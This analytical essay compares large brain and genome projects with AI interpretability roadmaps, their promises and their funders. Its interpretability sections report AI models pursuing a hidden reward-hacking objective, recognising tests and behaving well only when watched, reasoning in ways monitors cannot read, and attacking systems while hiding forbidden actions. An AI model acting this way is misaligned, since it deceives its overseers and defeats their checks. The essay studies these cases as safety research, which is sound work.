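Competition doesn't guarantee good management. On 31 August 2026 NIH announced a programme for teams of three to six investigators, worth about $1 million a year, and gave them 38 days to apply. "A month is crazy," a former grant recipient said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The HBP gave applicants seven weeks for its cognitive neuroscience call.

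The initiative's more sober goals did not protect its budget either. Congress pays for it from two sources, the institutes' regular ("base") budgets and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set aside a different amount for each year until 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Base budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
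| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act money rose by $298 million, so Congress cut its base budget by $238 million. The next year the Cures Act money fell as scheduled, but Congress did not restore the base. The total dropped by about 40% in 2024 and another 20% in 2025. It rose by a third in 2026, but The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported that researchers worried NIH would use some of the money to pay for several years of a grant upfront, leaving less for new grants.

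The Cures Act money has now run out. If Congress repeats the 2026 base budget, the initiative will get about $234 million in 2027, roughly a third of its peak. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million, the same as the 2022 base budget. The House bill contains no direct Cures Act funding for 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate has proposed $500 million more for NIH as a whole, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), but that does not determine the initiative's share. By early December the two chambers had not agreed, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December.

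These cuts are poor evidence about the quality of the science, because they came mostly from the timetable of the 2016 law and a budget manoeuvre in 2023. They show that a funder's political circumstances can matter more than a project's record. Despite its unrealistic promises and the public revolt against it, the HBP received much steadier EU funding from 2016 until it closed.

### The genome and its medical forecasts

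The Human Genome Project was another huge biology project that received public money, and it had a simple endpoint. It began in 1990 as a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. NIH and the US Department of Energy ran the American part, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the British part. Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished, two years early and for about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices.

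The Human Genome Project counted a sequence as finished if it had no more than one error in 10,000 letters, which another laboratory could check by reading the same piece of DNA again. This definition still allowed an incomplete genome to be called finished. The 2003 sequence covered 99% of the regions that contain genes but only about 92% of the whole genome. The rest, mostly repetitive DNA that the machines of the time could not put in order, was not completed until 2022.

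The project's planners also chose good intermediate steps. Before attempting most of the human genome, the teams sequenced the genomes of simpler organisms, including yeast in 1996 and the worm *C. elegans* in 1998. Biologists could use each of these immediately, whether or not the human sequence was finished. Markram planned a similar series of simulated animal brains, but his team never completed even a rodent's.

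Many biologists opposed the genome project at first. In 1990 Bernard Davis and colleagues at Harvard Medical School argued in Science that such a large central project would divert money from individual researchers, much as the HBP's critics later feared. Criticism of the genome project eased once it produced the sequence, so early protest is a weak predictor of failure.

The medical forecasts were much less accurate. When President Clinton announced a draft of the sequence in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". In 2001 Francis Collins, who led NIH's part of the project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted in JAMA that predictive genetic tests would be available for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. In 2010 Collins conceded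 in Nature that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Treatments that depend on the sequence have arrived since, especially for cancer and some inherited diseases, but more slowly and for fewer patients than the public had been told.

Markram's claims about mental disorders were no more extravagant than Clinton's. The genome project's reputation survived because its leaders had exaggerated what people would soon do with the sequence, but they delivered the sequence itself. The HBP's founders also exaggerated what they would build. When the simulated brain did not appear, they had only the tools to show, and most of the public had never heard of those.

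### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The HBP's defenders could reply that DNA is much simpler than a brain. A genome is a long string of four letters, and sequencing it meant repeating the same operation an enormous number of times. The MICrONS programme is a better test of whether neuroscience was ready for large projects, since its researchers studied the cortex at roughly the same time as the HBP.

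IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, started MICrONS in 2016. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the agency hoped to "reverse-engineer" the brain's methods of computation and apply them to machine learning. That goal was nearly as vague as simulating a brain, but IARPA also set researchers the clearly limited task of recording the activity of the neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex and then mapping the wiring of the same tissue. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had used this as an example of an impossible request.

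The New York Times (2025) put the cost of the MICrONS project at $100 million, less than a quarter of the EU's spending on the HBP. Groups at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University led the work. Researchers at Baylor showed videos to a mouse and recorded about 75,000 neurons in the part of its brain that handles vision. The groups then cut the tissue into some 28,000 slices, photographed each one with electron microscopes, and trained computers to trace every cell from slice to slice. The map, published in April 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells, of which about 84,000 are neurons, and 523 million synapses.

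The map has already revealed wiring patterns that could not be worked out from the shapes of cells alone. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, one of the papers published with it, found that excitatory neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect. Blue Brain's wiring rules did not include what each cell responded to. Other MICrONS researchers identified inhibitory neurons that connect only to particular types of cell.

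The data come from one mouse, and *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* acknowledges that people have checked the computer's tracing for only a subset of the neurons. IARPA's original hope remains unfulfilled. John Ngai, the BRAIN Initiative's director, wrote that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning from the brain is now "closer to 'yes'", but he named no AI system that had done so, and his agency had helped pay for the work.

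The next step is to map a whole mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the mapped piece. At the same cost and data size per cubic millimetre, this would cost $50 billion and produce 800 petabytes of data. Costs should fall a lot, but with the methods of 2025 the work would take decades or centuries. The researchers hope to finish in one decade, partly with BRAIN Initiative money. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute, who is optimistic about the mouse, told The New York Times that a human brain "feels like outside the range of what is possible".

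Neuroscience was therefore ready for a large project when the HBP began, or very soon after, but not for the one Markram advertised.

### A CERN for the brain

Supporters often called the HBP a "CERN for the brain". CERN is a facility that no single university could afford and that outsiders apply to use, and in that respect EBRAINS resembles it more than the original project did.

The comparison with CERN fits the science badly. Physicists built CERN's Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. The theory implied that either the Higgs or something else new had to show up below a certain energy, so engineers could work out how powerful the collider had to be even though the theory did not give the particle's mass. The HBP had no theory that predicted how many neurons a simulation needed, or how detailed they had to be, before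 it would reveal something about thinking.

A collider also produces new observations, while a brain simulator works out the consequences of existing ones. If the needed data are missing or contradictory, a bigger computer doesn't help. The closest equivalent of a collider in neuroscience would be a shared instrument for measuring brains, such as a large electron-microscope centre, and the team that built it would be more like MICrONS than Blue Brain.

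CERN also had two separate teams of about 3,000 scientists each look for the Higgs with different detectors, so that each could check the other's result. Both had found it by July 2012. The HBP could not check its results this way because it had no second team building a rival model of the same brain, whose predictions could be compared with its own.

European governments founded CERN by treaty in 1954, and each member state pays a share of CERN's budget based on its national income. A council of delegates from the member states approves the budget, now more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The HBP never had guaranteed funding of this kind, and EBRAINS doesn't either.

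### The projects side by side

| Project | Could an outsider check the endpoint? | Money in stages? | Who reviewed the work? | How many groups decided? | Main deliverable reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | Platforms yes, simulated brain hardly | Yes, in grants of two to three and a half years | Experts picked by the Commission, and the mediators in 2015 | One consortium, run by three people until 2015 | Platforms yes, simulated brain no |
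| Graphene Flagship | Products yes, "revolution" no | Yes, under the same scheme | Experts picked by the Commission | One consortium, with its leaders at different universities | Partly |
| BRAIN Initiative | Only for parts, such as cell atlases | Yes, each year | Independent scientists, for every application | Ten NIH institutes, plus other agencies | Many tools and atlases, no overall endpoint |
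| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes, each year | Independent scientists, and the sequencing centres checked one another | Two American agencies and several foreign funders | Yes, in 2003 |
| MICrONS | Map yes, better AI no | Yes, in phases | IARPA | One agency | Map yes, better AI not yet |

A conflict of interest is a more likely cause of trouble than staged funding or the number of groups in charge. Every funder released its money in stages, and the number of groups in charge doesn't separate the successes from the failures well, since one agency, IARPA, ran MICrONS. IARPA's managers did not compete for the money they gave out, whereas the HBP's board members voted on budgets that paid for their own projects. But the Graphene Flagship also divided money among its own members and avoided a crisis, so good managers can contain the risk.

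The endpoints column is the most informative. Researchers delivered the genome sequence and the mouse map, the two most definite products in the table, while the vaguer goals of brain-inspired AI and transformed industries are still some way off. The pattern also holds within the HBP, whose platforms had a deadline and a simple test, and opened on time. These cases support the fairly narrow claim that a project to build a scientific tool can succeed, even in an immature science, when its planners say exactly what the tool will be. Definite goals also make failure easier to see, which may push planners to choose goals they can reach.

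A definite goal does not guarantee that a project will be completed. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator designed to be more powerful than CERN's, had a specified size and energy. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because its estimated cost had more than doubled.

The comparison is also weak because five projects are too few to separate four possible causes, especially when several of those causes usually occur together. All five projects are well known, and people remember the genome project partly because it worked, so a list drawn up now will favour projects with definite goals that succeeded over those that failed and were forgotten. The projects were also in different sciences, and the difficulty of each goal is much easier to judge afterwards. A better study would take every large project that one funder approved over 20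 years or so, have people rate from the original proposals how definite the goals were, and only then look up what happened.

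## What interpretability roadmaps have promised and who pays for them

AI interpretability has no central programme like the genome project or MICrONS, and so no funder who could set an endpoint for it. Researchers work at large AI companies, start-ups, universities and non-profits, and their roadmaps are essays, research agendas and lists of company goals. The best-known promise is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nobody seems to have published a test showing that it can. But interpretability tools have helped people find some problems, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now put such practical work ahead of trying to understand models completely.

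### Probes and steering

A language model handles text in pieces of roughly a word each. For every piece, each layer of the model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can record every activation exactly and change any of them to see what happens. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. The difficulty is working out what the activations mean.

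The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that spots requests for help with a crime, researchers collect many such requests and many harmless ones, and record the list of activations, x, that each produces at one layer. A standard statistical fit then finds a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, such that the score

w · x + b

is positive for the criminal requests and negative for the others. The probe can then score new requests while the model runs, at almost no cost. But someone has to decide beforehand what to look for, and the probe may learn something that merely goes along with it in the examples, such as an angry tone.

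Researchers can also use activations to change what a model does, which is called steering. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one list of activations from the other to get a direction, v. Then they add or subtract a multiple of v while the model works on something else:

x′ = x − αv

If v represents, say, the model's suspicion that someone is testing it, subtracting v should make the model behave more as it would with a real user. The number α sets the strength of the change.

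### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also want to find things in a model that they did not think to look for. They first tried reading single neurons, which worked fairly well in models that recognise images. One neuron responded to cars, and it drew on others that responded to wheels. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

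A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following total as small as possible, where x̂ is the rewritten version of x:

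‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the f values to zero. A larger λ makes the description shorter and easier to read, but less accurate. People or another AI model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for "genres of music that express discontent".

Anthropic's interpretability team first showed that its method for finding features worked on a very small model with one layer. Eight months later it had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found more than 30 million features. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the team had found about 3% of them at most. When the team turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.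 This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does, but weaker evidence that the features as a whole describe how the model works, which the team acknowledged it had no rigorous way of checking.

### Attribution graphs

A list of concepts does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, Anthropic's researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features and run the result on a single prompt. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, delete the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph.

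Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing Texas with California inside the model, which then answered "Sacramento". They also found that Claude plans rhymes ahead when it writes poetry.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's March 2025 summary of this work, acknowledges its limits. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed might have come from the tools rather than the model. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few tens of words. The team also said that the graphs gave it satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. It chose the prompts and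 judged what was satisfying, so the share could be quite different for the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

### What people promised

Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes what its researchers hoped would become possible once they had solved superposition. It calls these hopes "aspirations", which is fair because nobody had yet solved superposition.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the most cautious of the field's general statements and the most widely backed, drawing on more than 20 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms step by step. The paper said that this work promised greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but that many problems had to be solved before most of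 the benefits could arrive. It gave no dates. Its co-authors included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both later explained why their teams were changing course.

Three months later, Amodei set out a much bolder goal, a "true 'MRI for AI'" that would very probably find a wide range of faults in the most advanced models, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would try to fix the model, then scan it again to see whether the fix had worked. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal was an earlier and somewhat easier step.

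He was less confident that the scan would arrive in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, years before the dates in his own bet. He called this a race and used it to argue for more research, laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He argued that a one- or two-year lead over China could give interpretability time to mature. Anthropic also stands to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so his forecast supported a policy he already favored for other reasons.

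OpenAI's researchers have not published a dated goal like Anthropic's, but one of them, Leo Gao, has argued for trying to understand models fully. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, which Gao wrote in December 2025 and presented as a personal opinion and not the view of OpenAI's team, compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers stop a program and inspect everything in it. Without one, they have to add print statements and guess from a few bits of output at a time. Gao also expected future AI to be very different from current models, and thought a fix was more likely to keep working if people knew why it worked.

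### How to test the 2027 goal

The words "reliably", "most" and "problems" in the goal are vague. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can work out what share of them a method finds. The obvious way around this is to plant problems deliberately and see whether people who don't know what they are can find them.

Anthropic had already run an exercise of this kind when Amodei wrote. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting mistakes in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

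The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour, and Amodei wrote only that "some of them" had used interpretability tools productively. All four teams knew there was something to find. The test also covered only one model with one objective, which is too little to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

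A larger exercise could test how reliably interpretability tools find problems in models. Suppose a team examined 30 models, each with a different planted problem, and found all 30. If its true success rate were only 90%, it would have had about a 4% chance of doing this (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so it could be fairly confident that its rate was above 90%. The team would still have to show that the planted problems were as hard to find as those that arise by accident in training. Testing a second set of models with nothing planted would show how often the tools raised false alarms. This would be expensive, but the company that set the goal has the models and researchers to do it.

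### What the tools have done so far

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how little error an autoencoder made when it reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, they called this a serious mistake. They could reduce the error, but did not know how small it had to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do.

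The team learned more when it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would cope better than an ordinary one with kinds of text not seen in training. This prediction was mostly wrong. Results were also poor when the team tried to make a model forget specific knowledge. The features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 the team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

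Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find that models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. The method has also helped people extract a hidden goal from a model. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring, but that people who already know what they are looking for should collect examples of it and build a probe.

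The most useful result in this record came from a steering vector, a simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. Lindsey's team made a vector for test awareness from a single pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model took the tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this method, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

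The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because steering removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because altering a model's activations may itself cause odd behaviour, and Google DeepMind's researchers say that telling this apart from the model's real behaviour is a core difficulty. But the original 0% was clearly wrong, and the company would have had trouble showing this from the model's answers alone.

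Researchers who want full understanding can point to progress on very small problems. In 2022 a team worked out how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …". The team's explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out the model's other main type of component. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

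To test whether an explanation is complete, researchers fix every component outside it at its average value and check whether the model can still do the task. If they take the average only over sentences of the kind being studied, some information about the task can leak back in. Gao's team averaged over all of the model's training text, which makes the test slightly harder to pass.

Gao acknowledges a large limitation. The team got these simple explanations by training new models designed to have few connections, so it was not explaining a model that anyone used. Gao hopes this work will lead to a readable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and that researchers can then use what they learn from it to tackle GPT-2. Gao also writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of.

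### The case against

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole approach is a mistake. They review several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One was meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a model, but its pictures barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so they can't have shown much about what the model had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another data set. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

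Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that full explanations are impossible in principle. The numbers that define an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and around a billion times smaller. If a model could be explained that briefly, they argue, nobody would have needed to make it so large. Any short explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

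The argument is strong against a complete explanation of a whole model, but weaker against answers to single questions. Lindsey's team did not need to understand all of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether it behaved differently in tests. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that single questions also require understanding everything, because you can't be certain of an answer about one behaviour until you rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. That is true if the goal is certainty, but people accept less than certainty from other kinds of test.

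Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer researchers to start with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so they are not neutral judges. But the steering vector used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a very similar tool, and it did better than the methods they criticise. Their claim that interpretability's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was too strong even in May 2025, two months after three teams had found the hidden objective.

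Criticism from Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team, is more awkward for the field because he helped to found it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised him as believing that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda's main reason is that it is very hard to prove that something is absent. Finding signs of deception in a model is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. The tools make errors, nobody has the right answers to check them against, and models seem to contain many messy special cases alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers tend to publish. A capable enough model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

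He does not want people to abandon the work. Reading a model's answers has serious weaknesses too, and he thinks a developer should use several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. Probes that take little compute could monitor everything a model does and flag suspicious cases for slower tests that take more resources. He makes one large exception to his pessimism, because he does not feel able to predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability.

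### The change of course

Google DeepMind's team acted on this view. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given in December, explained why the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Each project now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer. Its members pick a task on current models that stands in for the goal and gives a clear result, and they try the simplest methods first. Researchers who are just exploring get a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which they have to find such a task or move on.

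The team accepts that a stand-in task can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly think "I should lie now." The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any model that lied more carefully. The team also says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time. Gao replied that many of the practical methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

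Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main jobs are to catch misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and to find out why a model misbehaved.

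Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the models. Developers can often tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and people want to know why. The team has helped investigate several of these incidents.

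Such investigations are useful, but they start after somebody has noticed a problem, so they do not test the 2027 goal of detecting problems.

### The 2027 goal at the end of 2026

The new priorities could bring Anthropic closer to Amodei's goal, because a tool can find problems without explaining everything else in the model, and Lindsey's team is now working on such tools directly. In 2025 Amodei described reaching that goal by cataloguing features and circuits, which the team has moved away from.

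Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn the 2027 goal or said how it will decide whether it has met it. In January 2026 Amodei reported continued progress, writing that Anthropic could identify tens of millions of features in Claude and had begun to use interpretability methods to improve its safeguards (quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*). By September he was asking for more time, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he thought four areas would benefit: interpretability, operations, alignment and testing. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control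 of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

Anthropic did set one interpretability goal with a date and a simple check. In the version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap current in May 2026, it promised to systematically assess its models' alignment by 1 October. The assessments would use findings from interpretability research, and Anthropic would test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. It would publish the results in its risk reports or in system cards, the documents released with each new model.

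On 19 October Anthropic reported that evidence from interpretability "is featured in all recent system cards". It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals work best. Anthropic had said it would try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it could not meet them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether that happened here, because most of the goal was met and the replacement does not exist yet. The presence of interpretability evidence in all recent system cards also does not show how often it changed anyone's mind about a model.

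| Claim | Date set | Due | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (Amodei) | April 2025 | 2027 | Plant unknown problems in many models and count how many people find | Open. Three of four teams found the one objective planted in 2025 |
| "MRI for AI" for the most advanced models (Amodei) | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | The same, on the strongest models, with a count of false alarms | Open |
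| Alignment assessments that use interpretability findings (Anthropic) | Early 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Read the system cards and risk reports | Mostly met, then retired |
| A readable GPT-1 (Gao) | December 2025 | None | Switch off everything outside the explanation and see whether the model still works | Small parts of specially trained models explained |
| Progress on practical stand-in tasks (Google DeepMind) | Late 2025 | None, but useful within about ten years | Each project's own task | Replaced reverse-engineering as the team's main aim |
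| Greater assurance about AI behaviour (Sharkey and colleagues) | January 2025 | None | None given | Many of the listed problems remain open |

### Who pays

AI companies probably pay for most interpretability work, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't seem to have published what they spend on it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had paid for the work for about four years without getting any commercial value from it. In his essay a little later, he wrote that Anthropic would try to make interpretability a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation. Mortgage lenders, for example, are legally required to explain their decisions. So Anthropic funds interpretability partly to meet the 2027 goal and partly in the hope of making money from it, though how much each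 reason contributes is unknown.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Story So Far* mentions tens of millions of dollars for the whole field, but this outside figure is not much use because one start-up has raised more than that. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds interpretability tools, announced investments of $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Anthropic was among the investors in the earlier round. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users extravagantly. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and users had to report it. Goodfire offers the prospect of advanced AI that people can understand, but gives no date. Its investors can make money long before that happens if customers find the tools helpful.

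Philanthropists usually pay for interpretability as part of AI safety research. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of such research, invited applications for about $40 million in grants across 21 areas. Several areas involved looking inside models, but the announcement set aside no share for them. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought grantmakers close to Anthropic's leaders had given interpretability more attention than its results deserved, and wanted funders to scale it down.

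Governments have paid for less, and mostly for equipment. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by David Bau of Northeastern University, who co-wrote the list of open problems. His team is building a service that lets researchers run experiments on the insides of large models that they could not afford to run themselves, a smaller version of what EBRAINS does for brain simulation. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but gave no budget for it. Amodei had asked governments to require disclosure but not AI "MRI" scans, because the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what such a law should require of companies.

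| Source of money | Known sum | What the money is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not published | Reliable detection by 2027, current safety work and possible products |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | Practical safety tasks |
| OpenAI | Not published | No dated goal. Gao's case for full understanding is a personal one |
| Investors in Goodfire | At least $200 million | Tools that customers will buy, and eventually understandable AI |
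| Open Philanthropy | An unknown part of about $40 million | Technical safety research in general |
| National Science Foundation | $9 million | Shared access to the insides of large models |
| US AI Action Plan | None named | A research programme that includes interpretability |

None of the published sums depends on the 2027 goal. The only money that clearly does is in Anthropic's own budget, which isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it grew or shrank when Lindsey's team changed its priorities.

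## How far the comparison holds and what it suggests for funding

By late 2022, critics of interpretability were using the HBP as a warning. In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one critic argued that nobody can predict a very complex system except by running it, and that Anthropic therefore risked wasting its money the way the EU had wasted money on the HBP. Others replied that an AI model is much easier to study than a brain, and that bad management and hype might explain the HBP's troubles.

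The Human Brain Project's failure to build a simulated human brain is weak evidence about what is possible in principle. The board removed the project's leaders 16 months after the launch, before anyone had simulated enough of a brain to find out whether the simulation would predict how a real one behaves.

Other writers have compared interpretability with neuroscience as a whole. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the two fields swapping roles, with neuroscientists putting more weight on prediction while machine-learning researchers look for explanations. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that people can't explain how they make their own decisions, and doubt that anyone will be able to do so for an AI model of similar complexity. But nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of interpretability roadmaps with the HBP. The comparison below and the funding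 practices it suggests are inferences from the records of both, although some funders already follow a few of these practices.

### Where the two are alike

Neither the HBP's founders nor interpretability researchers agreed on a test for understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. Researchers in the field do not share a formal definition of the "mechanistic description" they are trying to produce. Anthropic's team, for example, decided for itself which of its attribution graphs were satisfying. Grace Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

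People in both fields have also counted tools as results. The HBP counted data sets, models and users without knowing how many users came from outside the project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would give a readable account of any activation, but later wrote that it had learned little from its first six months of work about whether they could.

In both cases, the builders have done much of the judging. The HBP's board members voted on budgets that paid for their own projects, and the Commission's final assessors interviewed insiders but no critics. Anthropic set its own goal for alignment assessments, reported on it and retired it. AuditBench, a set of test models for people who look for hidden faults, has 11 authors, ten of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. This is less serious than the HBP's conflicts of interest, because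 the team released the models for anyone to use and reported poor results for several popular tools in the field.

The last similarity is weaker. A critic who commented on Google DeepMind's essay complained that one approach had been "so dominant for years", much as neuroscientists complained about Markram's simulation. But Markram's committee could remove 18 laboratories from the HBP's core, and nobody in interpretability has had that power. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders because they found them promising, and Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on them after its own experiments went badly, whereas the HBP changed course only after a public revolt.

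### Complete access to a microprocessor

The most obvious difference is that researchers can read and alter every number in an AI model. But complete access does not by itself give understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understood.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Other people had photographed its circuits under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors, or switches, were connected. They used this complete connectome to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three of the games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

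They first disabled one transistor at a time, the equivalent of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others. A neuroscientist interpreting these results might report a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the transistors perform simple operations such as adding, and only some games happened to depend on them while starting up.

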